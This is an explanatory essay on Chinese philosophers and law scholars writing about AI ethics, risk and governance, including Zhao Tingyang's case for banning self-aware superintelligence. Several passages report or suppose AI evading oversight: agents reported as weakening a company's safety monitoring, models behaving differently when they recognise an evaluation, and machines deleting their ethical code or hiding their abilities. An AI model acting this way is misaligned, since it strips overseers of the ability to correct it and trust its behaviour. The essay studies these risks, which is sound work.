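# Chinese Philosophers and Legal Scholars on AI Ethics and Risk

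## Who the scholars are and how their work reaches policymakers

In China, philosophers, ethicists, historians of science and law professors write about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people and how the state should govern it. Some of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and ask whether anyone should build it. Others write about current issues such as facial recognition and the ethics of medical research. The legal scholars have gone furthest in making practical proposals. One group, led by Zhou Hui, has drafted a complete national AI law, the Model Law, and revised it several times. Another, which includes Zhang Linghan, published its own version, the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024. Law professors also disagree about who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

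The scholars' writing has no legal force. China regulates AI through separate rules for separate problems, and as of spring 2026 it had no general AI law. Any influence the scholars have on policy comes through officials who read their work, fund it or appoint them to committees.

The table lists ten of these scholars. CASS is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy in Beijing.

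| Scholar | Discipline | Post or institution | Main AI theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Tingyang 赵汀阳 | Philosophy | CASS, Institute of Philosophy | Superintelligence |
| Jiang Xiaoyuan 江晓原 | History of science | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Whether to develop advanced AI at all |
| He Huaihong 何怀宏 | Ethics | Peking University | Limits on what AI may do |
| Liu Yongmou 刘永谋 | Philosophy of science and technology | Renmin University of China | Technocracy (government by technical methods and experts) |
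| Duan Weiwen 段伟文 | Philosophy of science and technology | CASS, Research and Promotion Center for Artificial Intelligence | Deep ethical risks |
| Wang Guoyu 王国豫 | Ethics of science and technology | Professor of philosophy, Fudan University; director of its Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future | Ethics of AI research and use |
| Cheng Sumei 成素梅 | Philosophy of science | Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Social change brought by AI |
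| Sun Weiping 孙伟平 | Philosophy of value | Shanghai University | AI and human values |
| Zhou Hui 周辉 | Law | Deputy director, Cyber and Information Law Research Office, CASS Institute of Law | A national AI law (Model Law) |
| Zhang Linghan 张凌寒 | Law | Professor and director, Institute for AI Law and Governance, China University of Political Science and Law | A national AI law (Scholars' Draft) |

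Half of these posts are recent and documented. Fudan University's staff page *Guoyu Wang* (2026), dated June, gives Wang's post, and the byline of an April 2026 newspaper essay gives Zhang's. Zhou held the post listed above in late 2025. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on superintelligence, lists Duan and Liu as expert advisers from CASS and Renmin University. For Zhao, Jiang, He, Cheng and Sun, the table gives only the institution each is mainly associated with, and some may have retired or moved.

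### What CASS is

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its researchers work full time in institutes divided by discipline, and the state expects them both to publish and to supply analysis to the leadership. For university professors, who teach and answer to their universities, policy advice is extra work.

In practice, the distinction is unclear. Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan*, a profile from his 2020–21 fellowship, describes him as heading a department at the CASS Institute of Philosophy while holding a chair at the academy's own university. Some of the scholars with the best official connections, including Wang and Zhang, are not at CASS. A CASS affiliation probably helps a researcher get policymakers' attention, but it does not make a philosopher's essay government advice.

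### Routes from scholarship to policy

The most common route is state research funding. From 2017 to 2022, Duan was chief researcher on a major National Social Science Fund project about the "intelligence revolution" and the growing place of technology in human life. This was state-funded philosophy rather than advice ordered by a ministry. Wang's work has come closer to such advice. Fudan University's *Wang Guoyu* lists a 2017–2020 project, under the National Key Research and Development Program, on ethical, policy and regulatory frameworks for precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient). Here the state paid a philosopher to think about rules, although the rules were for medicine. Such a grant is evidence that the state wanted someone to study the question, but not that any ministry used the answer.

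The stated purpose of Wang's institute includes advising policymakers. Fudan and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists' societies, founded it in November 2022. Fudan University's *Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future* (2026), a notice for postdoctoral applicants, lists the institute's tasks, which include strategy research, building an influential think tank on technology ethics, and making China's voice heard on global problems.

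Expert committees offer a shorter path, because a committee can issue a document in a ministry's name. In September 2021 the AI governance committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats this as the first hint that worries about the safety of the most advanced AI were entering Chinese policy. It also cautions that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the party leadership's views. Wang has the clearest committee seat of the scholars in the table. AI-HSS (2025), a unit of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, introduced Wang at a lecture in December 2025 as a member of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Such a seat gives a philosopher the chance to comment on policy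 early, but outsiders seldom learn who argued for what, so it is hard to credit a clause to a particular member.

Scholars also write for party and state newspapers. In April 2026 *China Daily*, the main English-language state newspaper, ran Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Zhang traces China's AI rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to companion chatbots in 2026, and finds that regulators wait for a concrete problem, write a narrow rule for it, and build the next rule on the last. Zhang calls this "small, fast and targeted" and recommends it as an alternative to a single comprehensive statute.

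This is slightly odd coming from someone who led the drafting of a broad statute. Zhang reconciles the two at the end of the essay by describing the narrow rules as a stage on the way to "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". Zhang wrote the essay in English for *China Daily*'s think tank, so it is better suited to explaining Chinese policy to foreigners than to persuading Chinese officials to change it.

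Chinese-language party newspapers are a better way to reach policymakers, and the clearest example is a computer scientist, Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018. In late 2023, Gao published two articles in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department. He wrote that AI as general as human intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity".

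The last route is through international bodies. Zhang was one of 39 experts the Secretary-General appointed to the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which produced the reports titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. A Chinese law professor therefore took part while the UN worked out its first general position on AI. The Chinese members of a later UN panel have different backgrounds. When the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the two Chinese members were Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, according to the 26th issue of AI Safety in China.

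Duan's international work includes the World Internet Conference, China's highest-profile forum on internet governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, organises the conference. In November 2025 the conference's AI safety programme released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. The report proposes a UN-centred framework with shared safety tests, cross-border early warnings, and emergency procedures that could include suspending a dangerous experiment or halting a model's release.

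Duan, Zhang and Liu are among the roughly 40 experts and contributors listed in the report. None of the three was in the writing group, whose members came from Zeng's institutes, the conference staff and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list combines programme members and invited experts with people who "provided contents or comments", so outsiders can't tell whether Duan wrote a page or commented on a draft. AI Safety in China suggested in issue 24 that the report might influence the CAC's views because the conference is close to the regulator. The same issue noted that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety.

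### Concordia AI and whom its reports cover

Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese views on AI risk comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. It advises on AI safety and governance in China, helps build up technical safety research there, and promotes international cooperation. It has also published a series of reports on the state of AI safety in China since October 2023, most recently in July 2026.

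The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) includes no views from China's philosophers. Its chapter on expert views covers scientists such as Gao, executives and investors such as Kai-Fu Lee, and policy figures such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Of the ten scholars in the table, only Zhang appears by name, in the chapter on domestic governance, as leader of a draft law. That chapter also covers the Model Law, which it credits to unnamed "experts" from CASS.

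The way Concordia AI selects people explains a good deal of this. The 2024 edition covers "frontier" risks, meaning those from the most capable general models and from specialised AI in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Someone who writes about how AI affects work or human dignity falls largely outside that scope. Concordia AI's later review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), drew expert views from major AI conferences, international dialogues, state media and one government-backed think tank. The organisation chose these sources for their prominence and influence on policy, and concentrated on experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks. It also counted forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where 15 of 107 dealt with safety and governance in 2024, compared with 10 of 133 the year before. A method like this will find people who speak at conferences but mostly miss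 a philosopher who publishes long essays in journals, even if many officials read them.

The newsletter has since included more work by lawyers, apparently because they had begun writing about the kind of risk it covers. Issue 24 put an essay by Zhou Hui under expert views on AI risks, and issue 26, in the spring of 2026, put new proposals from both drafting groups there. Zhou was now arguing that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development of AI systems that pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future.

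Concordia AI also discloses its interests in this field. In the 2024 report, it described itself as independent, with no government or political funding, but said that it advises on policy in China and had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said the fees were unrelated to the report. It also held an expert post in an AI industry alliance that four central government departments oversee.

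Its ties to official bodies have grown since then. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a partner of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and in 2026 it joined the AI safety working group of TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety, whose chair also directs the lab. It therefore has some reason to present Chinese AI safety as a serious and growing field. Its newsletter does print unwelcome findings, such as the silence at the World Internet Conference, so bias is more likely to affect whom it covers than what it reports about them.

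### Evidence of influence

Observers disagree about how much scholars' work affects policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses the China analyst Matt Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the thinkers and commentators who help to inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it. On this view, a scholar can influence policy without meeting a regulator, by supplying the terms regulators think in.

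Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, is more sceptical about scholars' influence. Its September 2025 article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that academics were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had grown much more cautious, and that many of the academic discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". It adds that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and preferred to work through a technical framework that TC260 updates each year.

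This is one observer's tentative impression, given without detailed examples. The part about binding rules is also out of date. In April 2026 Chinese agencies issued two sets of binding rules within ten days, one on the ethics review of AI projects and one on companion chatbots. But these were narrow measures of the sort Zhang described in *China Daily*. China did not issue a general AI law of the kind Zhang and Zhou had each drafted, and state media carried two articles that month against passing one, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026).

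The scholars have access to policymakers. Officials from the legislature's legal affairs commission, the CAC and the ministries of foreign affairs and of science and technology attended a meeting that discussed the Scholars' Draft, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. But no binding rule can be clearly traced to a scholar's proposal. Industry's influence is much easier to trace. In 2023 regulators published a strict first draft of their rules on generative AI, companies objected, and the final version was looser. The companion chatbot rules changed in a similar direction. The draft required a human to take over when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking, while the final version calls for the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. On this evidence, I think professors have less influence than companies on the wording of rules, though any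 influence on how officials frame a problem would be harder to trace.

### Limits on what scholars can publish

Chinese journals, newspapers and publishing houses work under party supervision, and their editors reject writing that crosses political lines. Nobody has published a list of those lines for AI ethics. The closest evidence is the tests that developers use on their models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample safety questions developed partly by a key body in the drafting of a national AI standard. Under these questions, calls for human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research can count as a form of "terrorism and extremism". The questions apply to chatbot output rather than scholarly articles, but authors in China have every reason to know that officials think this way about research.

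Chinese scholars can write about some subjects that a foreign reader might expect to be off limits. Gao raised the possibility of human extinction in the party's own newspapers, and Duan planned to use the Berggruen fellowship to write a full report on the ethics of facial recognition, including what China could learn from attitudes in other societies. Directly criticizing how the party and the police use AI is far riskier. So when a Chinese scholar writes at length about the dangers of AI but leaves out the state's own uses of it, the omission is poor evidence of what that scholar thinks.

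## Arguments for limiting advanced AI: Zhao Tingyang, Jiang Xiaoyuan, He Huaihong and Liu Yongmou

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at a state academy, wants the world to ban some kinds of AI before anyone builds them. His proposal depends on a disputed claim about machine self-awareness. Jiang Xiaoyuan, He Huaihong and Liu Yongmou argue for different limits. Jiang doubts that people should develop advanced AI at all, He Huaihong would restrict what machines can do, and Liu is mostly concerned with the power of technical experts.

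### Zhao's four near-term worries

Zhao is best known for Tianxia ("all under heaven"), a theory of world order that he later applied to AI. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding devoted *The Bostrom of China?*, a full issue of a newsletter of translations, to a long essay by Zhao on the subject. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea of AI taking control.

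Zhao starts with four problems that could arise without superintelligence. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several). Zhao later calls self-driving cars useful tools that threaten nobody, so the worry seems to be about how to program their decisions.

Zhao also discusses unemployment, arguing that Marx failed to foresee high technology. By 2020 he had come to think that job losses would be temporary, because past technological revolutions destroyed production jobs but created service and knowledge jobs. He worried more about the loss of work as an experience. If machines do the work and also replace most dealings with other people, only entertainment is left. His optimism about jobs looks weaker now, because AI also does a good deal of the knowledge work that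 displaced workers were supposed to move into.

Zhao also warns that AI could provide for people's welfare but damage their relationships, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, a report on a December 2017 meeting. The reasoning is that people matter to one another partly because they need one another, so a system that met every need would make other people unnecessary. This probably overstates how much friendship depends on people being useful to each other. But Chinese regulators evidently share some of the worry, since they wrote rules for companion chatbots in 2026.

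The last near-term problem is weapons. At the 2017 workshop, Zhao called weaponization the most dangerous threat from AI and suggested a worldwide agreement. Within about a year, he considered a different danger the greatest.

### Self-awareness and the safety conditions

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that AI will become dangerous through self-consciousness, not capacity. In his view, a program that beats everyone at the board game Go is harmless, however strong it gets. The threat would come from a system that could do whatever it wanted because it could examine its own rules and write new ones, especially if it invented a language as flexible as human language.

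Zhao thinks that teaching this system human values would make it worse. Much AI safety research aims at something close to that, so his reasons matter:

- People's values conflict, so an AI with one group's values would oppose everyone else.
- An AI with emotions and values of its own would add to human conflict.
- A superintelligence would have no reason to keep an ethical code that served only humans, and would delete it like a virus.

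He would prefer a mind with no desires. His example is the Monkey King of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Even when the gods imprisoned him under a mountain, the Monkey King was not made safe, and he stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha.

In Zhao's account, an AI deletes its ethical code because it wants freedom, but it is not clear where that desire would come from if nobody gave the AI any. An AI with no preferences would also have no reason to carry out a task, so developers have to give it some goals, and the practical question is which ones. Li Chenyang, another philosopher who took part in the Berggruen Institute's discussions, accepts that advanced AI would end humanity's special status but concludes that people should make it as ethical as they can.

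Zhao's essays set several safety conditions for superintelligence. One is that people and machines have almost unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that they do not compete for it. This would help less than it seems, because Zhao himself says that power and status are valuable only when they are scarce, and abundant energy would not change that.

The AI would also need a self-destruct program that went off if the system tried to modify or delete its own code. Zhao calls this a "Gödelian" detonator, after the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The hope is that the AI would be similarly unable to detect the detonator. But Gödel's theorem is about what a system can prove, and a program could leave a piece of code out of a copy of itself without proving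 anything about that code.

Zhao admits that the detonator is a philosopher's fantasy and might fail. The AI might crack it, or a disturbed AI might deliberately set it off after people came to depend on the system for survival. So the only sure protection is a ban on all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

### Technical progress as a gamble

The fullest case for the ban is in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese volume the Berggruen Institute published in March 2020. The institute's China Center had been bringing philosophers and AI scientists together since late 2017. Seventeen thinkers, most of them versed in Confucianism, Daoism or Buddhism, contributed chapters. Zhao's chapter is titled *The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble*.

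He takes two ideas from ancient Chinese thought. *Shengsheng*, from the *Book of Changes*, roughly means the continued flourishing of life. *Zuo* means making, and Zhao thinks the character originally showed a farm tool breaking the soil. Early people made things so that they would have a future, and Zhao turns this into a limit on all technology. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of technology is to secure human life, so people should not develop anything that could destroy the species or civilization.
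2. A self-aware AI more capable than people could do that, and nobody can guarantee control over it in advance.
3. A bet that could end humanity is irrational even if the possible winnings are huge.
4. Individuals, companies and states that each pursue their own benefit will make the bet anyway.
5. So humanity should prohibit self-aware superintelligence, and it needs a world authority to enforce the prohibition.

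One could object that refusing a technology is also risky, since AI might prevent other disasters. Zhao gives no probability below which a risk becomes acceptable, and a rule against any chance of extinction would probably prohibit a lot of biological research. But a much weaker rule would still be enough for his purpose if the chance of catastrophe is substantial.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that danger begins with self-awareness. Zhao says that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, so making such a machine more powerful does not make it more threatening. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This is a problem whether or not the agents were conscious. Zhao could reply that OpenAI found out and stayed in charge, but a more capable agent that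 behaved the same way without self-awareness would be harder to control, and his ban would not cover it.

Zhao's confidence came partly from what AI could not do in 2020. He held that a Turing machine, an ordinary computer following preset rules, would calculate forever if asked for the last digit of pi, and would get stuck on the sentence "This sentence is a lie". Today's chatbots answer that pi has no last digit and explain the paradox. He also held that such machines could not create anything. He thought AI might one day answer questions about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but only by drawing on what people had already thought. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the hypothesis with the help of AI.

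This shows that a computer program can do much of what Zhao reserved for open, creative minds, though it doesn't prove that AI is self-aware. It also makes his ban hard to apply. He saw language as the mark of self-reflection, and suggested that a machine that could answer questions as thoughtfully as a person should count as a thinking being. Language models have since passed versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Conversation is probably a poor test of self-awareness, but without it a regulator could not tell which systems to prohibit.

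Zhao is more convincing when he says that better tools do not automatically become a new kind of being. He compares them to viruses and fish, which evolved to near perfection without turning into anything higher. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, similarly rejects the common view that narrow AI develops continuously into superintelligence, and finds technological, philosophical and ontological breaks between the two. If there is a break, though, it could come with little warning.

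### Tianxia and the replies to Zhao

The world authority in the argument's conclusion is the Tianxia system, which would bring every country into one political unit. Members would put reducing mutual harm ahead of maximizing their own interests, and nobody's life could improve unless everyone's did. Zhao thinks existing politics, including democracy, cannot achieve this, because adding up what is rational for each person does not produce what is rational for all.

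Zhao describes a real problem, but his solution, a world government, depends on that problem already being solved. States that cannot agree to limit AI are unlikely to agree on a world government first, and even without one they have limited nuclear and chemical weapons by treaty, though imperfectly. Zhao himself also warns that a small class might keep life extension and enhanced intelligence for itself, use its technology to hold everyone else down and never give up power. It is hard to see why the same people could not capture a world authority that had no rival.

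In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who edited the volume and directs the China Center, gives reasons why other Chinese philosophers are calmer. Song points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else in the universe. Daoist stories are full of immortals, and an AI might be one more kind of superior being. The *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal, and all three traditions tell people to look first at their own faults. On this view, people who are not ethical themselves will not make ethical AI.

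This is a good reply to part of Zhao's case. He says that even a benevolent superintelligence would leave people spiritually bereft, because they would lose their sovereignty. Someone who never thought humans were sovereign would lose less. But the reply does not address extinction, because people cannot accept a change that kills them. Zhao draws his argument for a ban from the *Book of Changes*, the same text that Song's philosophers find reassuring, so the tradition does not settle the matter.

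Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence. This view was common when the volume came out in 2020, but it is much harder to defend now that AI solves mathematical problems no one had been able to solve.

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, replies differently in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, 2019). He accepts that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy people. But he thinks the pessimists are inconsistent, because they deny that human nature has to change and then despair when machines improve. He argues that people raise their own intellectual powers as they invent AI, and will from now on consciously take part in their own evolution. Whether this is reassuring depends on how fast people can improve, and there is no sign of them improving within months,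 as AI systems do.

### What the 2022 book changes

Zhao developed the argument in a short book of ten chapters. Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains that the myth in the book's title is the arrival of a superintelligence that displaces humans as subjects, and the elegy is for what then happens to them. Zhao now calls the danger "de-existence", meaning that the existence of one kind of being puts another's at risk. He keeps both the self-destruct mechanism and the Tianxia system.

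The book explains more fully how a machine might escape its rules. Zhao argues that if an AI invented a universal language equal to a human one, it could use that language to reinterpret and rebuild every program system, including its own. This idea appeared in the 2019 paper, but the book has a chapter on it.

ChatGPT appeared in the same year, and AI became fluent by learning human languages without having to invent one. AI now also writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. It is therefore helping to rebuild AI systems, under human direction, by a more ordinary route than Zhao had in mind.

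### Jiang Xiaoyuan on rebellious and obedient machines

Jiang, the historian of science, was worried about AI before most people in China were. In April 2015 he spoke to the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* for Liu Liyuan's article *人工智能是人类的"终结者"吗？* ("Is AI humanity's Terminator?"). He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans are doing. He said human-level AI might take decades to reach, but forecasts for the step from there to superintelligence ranged from two years to 30. If people were going to lose control of AI, he said, the loss would start when AI reached human level and be complete by the time it became superintelligent.

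Jiang disagreed with those who thought a copy could never surpass its original, because no theorem proves this and children are often cleverer than their parents. He also described a game-playing program on his computer that learned from expert games on the internet. His win rate against it fell below 20%. He then found a Ming-dynasty move that was missing from the online databases, and with it he won 70% of the time. He said he would be frightened if a program decided for itself to start learning from opponents who kept beating it.

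A version of this came soon afterwards, in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. People had still written its learning method. Jiang's broader point, that breakthroughs are unpredictable and may come quickly, has held up well.

Jiang's claims about rebellion are harder to check. He suggested that rebellious machines would agree never to pass the Turing test, to avoid alarming anyone. If so, a machine's failure to look intelligent would not show that it was safe, and hardly any evidence could count against the theory. Researchers can and do test a narrower version, because current models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. Jiang also thought the internet had removed a limit on robots. A single robot can hold only so much computing power, but a networked one could control thousands of computers and order parts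 for whatever it was building.

In later essays Jiang sorted the threats by time. The near-term ones are mass unemployment and military use, and the medium-term one is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The ultimate threat, Jiang holds, is that even perfectly obedient AI would ruin human life, because people with nothing left to do would lose their reason for living and their civilization would decay.

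Jiang goes further than Zhao, who also fears the end of work but would still allow tools that lack self-awareness. If Jiang is right, making AI safe and obedient solves only the medium-term problem. But he needs to show that people find meaning only in things they are forced to do, and many retired people find it in gardening and spending time with their grandchildren. A society could also keep some work for humans, which would be far easier than stopping AI research everywhere.

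Some Chinese writers thought the subject overblown. *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界*, an essay from 2016, the year the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, holds that under existing conditions machines would not run out of control in any new sense, only in the way an aircraft or a dam can. The essay argues that the real issue is how to stop a few people from using technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity. The point about misuse is still a good one, but the comparison with dams has aged badly, because an AI system, unlike a dam, can look for ways around the people monitoring it.

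### He Huaihong's limits on ability and violence

He Huaihong, an ethicist, compares people's relations with things, with one another and with machines in a 2018 essay. Machines are things made by people, and for most of history people could control things, including animals much stronger than themselves, because people were more intelligent. Intelligent machines could take away that advantage. People would then no longer relate to machines as owners to tools, and they could not count on machines to treat them as fellow humans do.

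He Huaihong proposes a preventive ethics of minimum rules. Developers should restrict a machine's means and abilities before they try to give it good purposes. Machines should stay specialised and small and, as far as possible, have no capacity for violence. Like Zhao, he doubts that people can rely on values put into a machine, but his limits do not depend on detecting self-awareness, because they cover things an inspector can check, such as whether a robot carries a gun.

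However, AI developed in the opposite direction. The leading systems are now large and general, which is partly why they are useful. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep violent uses of AI. Even a complete ban on violent uses would not cover an AI that did damage by breaking into computer networks or persuading people to do things. The rule against violence is probably the most practical part of the proposal, since states have agreed to limits on particular weapons before.

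In *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, Li Jianhua (2024) doubts that humans have an ethical relation with machines. Li argues that ethical relations, laws and orders are exclusive to humans and would remain so even if superintelligence arrived. In Li's view, robots bear no responsibility because they lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. People bear all of it, and the "ethics of robots" is the ethics of those who design and use them.

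This is useful as a rule about blame because it stops a company from blaming its product. Part of the reasoning is out of date, though, since current AI systems can produce explanations of what they did, even if these are not always accurate. Li's assurance that superintelligence would not overturn humanity's ethical world is about who counts as a moral subject. A machine could kill a great many people without being a moral subject, so He Huaihong's limits would still be worth having.

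### Liu Yongmou and limited technocracy

Liu asks who should control technology. He published his book *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* in 2021. The Berggruen Institute's *Is Technology a "Smart" Drug?* (2021), an announcement for a discussion of the book, describes a "rebellion of technology" in which technology no longer needs science to justify it. The features of the resulting world include technological governance and the redesign of human minds and bodies.

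Liu's main theory is about technocracy, which he breaks down into two principles: society should run on scientific methods, and people with technical training should hold power. He thinks a modern state needs some technocracy, but that it becomes dangerous when experts start to set society's aims. In a limited technocracy, political institutions would set the aims, experts would choose the means, and someone would also have to govern the experts.

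For AI, this seems to imply that neither engineers nor companies should have the final say on which systems to build. They could test a model and report its dangers, but a public authority would decide whether to restrict it. The authority's technical tools would need limits too, so that a government could not justify unlimited surveillance by calling it AI safety. This arrangement is more modest than Zhao's world government and could start with existing institutions.

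Limited technocracy is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because it identifies who may restrict AI but sets no level of risk at which they must. Officials who oversee AI also depend on experts to tell them what a model can do, and many of those experts work for the companies that built it. The theory is also difficult to apply in China, where the party-state both sets the political aims and uses the technology. Limits on the state's own use would need a body independent enough to enforce them.

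Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, offer a procedure that could fill part of the gap. They agree with Zhao that people should not build everything they can. Instead of a permanent ban, they suggest assessing decisions in advance, adjusting the rules as the technology changes, and stopping at stages to reconsider. This would suit technologies whose early mistakes people can correct, but it would do little against a system that escaped control between two reviews, which is the case Zhao has in mind.

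## Ethics for AI in research and daily life: Duan Weiwen, Wang Guoyu, Cheng Sumei and Sun Weiping

Most Chinese writing on AI ethics is about systems that people already use or that laboratories are building now. Duan Weiwen, Cheng Sumei and Sun Weiping ask what these systems do to society, work and people's sense of their own worth. Wang Guoyu is more interested in how researchers can deal with ethics while they build the systems. In April 2026 China brought in rules requiring some AI projects to go to an ethics committee before work starts, so we can compare the scholars' proposals with them.

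### Duan's deep-seated risks

Duan earned a degree in physics before moving to philosophy, according to the Berggruen Institute, and he published a book on the ethics of cyberspace in 2002. He discusses the risks of AI and the life sciences in *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025). He argues that new technologies change the sociotechnical system, meaning people, institutions and machines and the ways they depend on one another. In his view, deep-seated risks come from the structure of that system.

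If a medical chatbot gives someone the wrong dose, that is an ordinary risk, and the developer can fix the fault. But if the chatbot is nearly always right, patients may stop seeing doctors, and hospitals may then train fewer of them. The country would then have fewer people who would notice if the chatbots went wrong, even though the developer had no fault to fix.

Duan thinks that people's sense of what is risky belongs to the same system, because it depends on what they already use, whom they trust and what the rules allow. In his view, it also changes with experience and argument. He treats risk perception and ethical norms as shared working assumptions that the groups concerned keep updating. He sees this as good for innovation, presumably because a society that treats its rules as provisional can let a project go ahead and tighten the rules later.

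This is a sensible attitude to a technology whose effects nobody knows yet. However, people get used to things that harm them. A company that sells facial recognition gains if the public stops noticing the cameras, and a norm based on public feeling would loosen when someone ought to object.

Duan proposes five measures. They are applied here to an example that is not Duan's, an AI companion (a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner).

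- **Ethical boundaries for inquiry.** Researchers would not run some experiments at all, such as testing which messages make lonely users unable to stop talking.
- **Ethical and legal thresholds.** Stricter duties would begin at a set point, such as a minimum age or a number of hours of use a day.
- **Open governance.** Users, parents and psychiatrists would help to write and revise the rules, along with the company and the regulator.
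- **Public literacy.** Schools would teach that the companion's affection is a product, and that its maker may earn more the longer people talk to it.
- **Proportionality.** A character for practising French would face light rules, and a simulated spouse much heavier ones.

China already has one such threshold, a ban on AI companions for minors that took effect in July 2026. Tong Shijun (2026) mentions it in an essay on AI and human dignity for the business news outlet Yicai. An age limit is fairly easy to write, but it doesn't address the deeper part of the problem, which is that nobody knows what happens to friendship and marriage when millions of adults have a companion that never gets tired of them.

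The measure about boundaries fits awkwardly with the rest of Duan's account. If all ethical norms are provisional, then the limits on research are too, and researchers can expect them to change. Provisional rules are acceptable for AI companions, because a regulator can correct a bad one. They would not help with the risk of extinction that Zhao wants to rule out in advance, because no one would survive to correct them.

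### Cheng and Sun on work and human value

In *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution*, Cheng (2024) makes the broader claim that digital technology has removed the assumptions on which much of ordinary ethics rests. Cheng begins with economic ethics, which has mostly assumed that things belong to someone, and argues that digital life has overturned this assumption by getting people used to sharing. The argument works well for software and music, which people can copy without taking them from anyone else. It works less well for AI because, although many people can use the strongest models, a few companies own them and can raise the price or cut users off.

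Cheng argues that intelligent machines challenge the ethics people have built around work. Most societies treat hard work as a virtue partly because somebody has to do it, and this reason weakens when a machine can do the job. Cheng wants a new ethics to include "leisure labour", which seems to mean activity that people choose for its own sake. Cheng is much more hopeful than Jiang, who expects people to lose their reason for living once they have nothing they must do. But people doing leisure labour would still need an income, which again raises the question of who owns the machines.

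The part about autonomy is the strongest. Cheng points to algorithms that persuade and manipulate people without their noticing, and to technology that enters the body and mind. Consent normally counts because it expresses what a person wants. If a recommendation system has shaped those wants for a year, the person's agreement is much weaker evidence of a free choice, and a longer consent form would not help.

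Cheng adds that acts of knowing are becoming ethical acts. On one reading, someone who passes on an AI's answer without checking it shares responsibility if it is wrong. The new framework would start from a "relational self", a person formed partly by relations with others, instead of a separate individual. Cheng (2025), in *On the Mutual Rebirth of Science-Technology and Philosophy in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that technology now challenges the foundations of traditional philosophy, so philosophers and engineers have to rebuild them together. This may be true, but engineers would find it hard to derive design rules from it.

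Sun puts related worries in Marxist terms. Marx used "alienation" to describe how something people have made becomes a power over them. His factory workers made goods that belonged to someone else, on machines that set the pace. In a 2020 article on AI and "new alienation", Sun argues that AI alienates people in new ways. People become appendages of a fast-moving automated society that they cannot follow. Machines also push some people out of work altogether, and these "digital poor" may feel that their existence is pointless. Humanlike robots and machine parts in human bodies also blur the idea of what a human is.

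The point about the digital poor is an important change from Marx. His workers were exploited, but they could strike because employers needed them. People whose labour nobody wants lack that power, and paying them a benefit would not give it to them.

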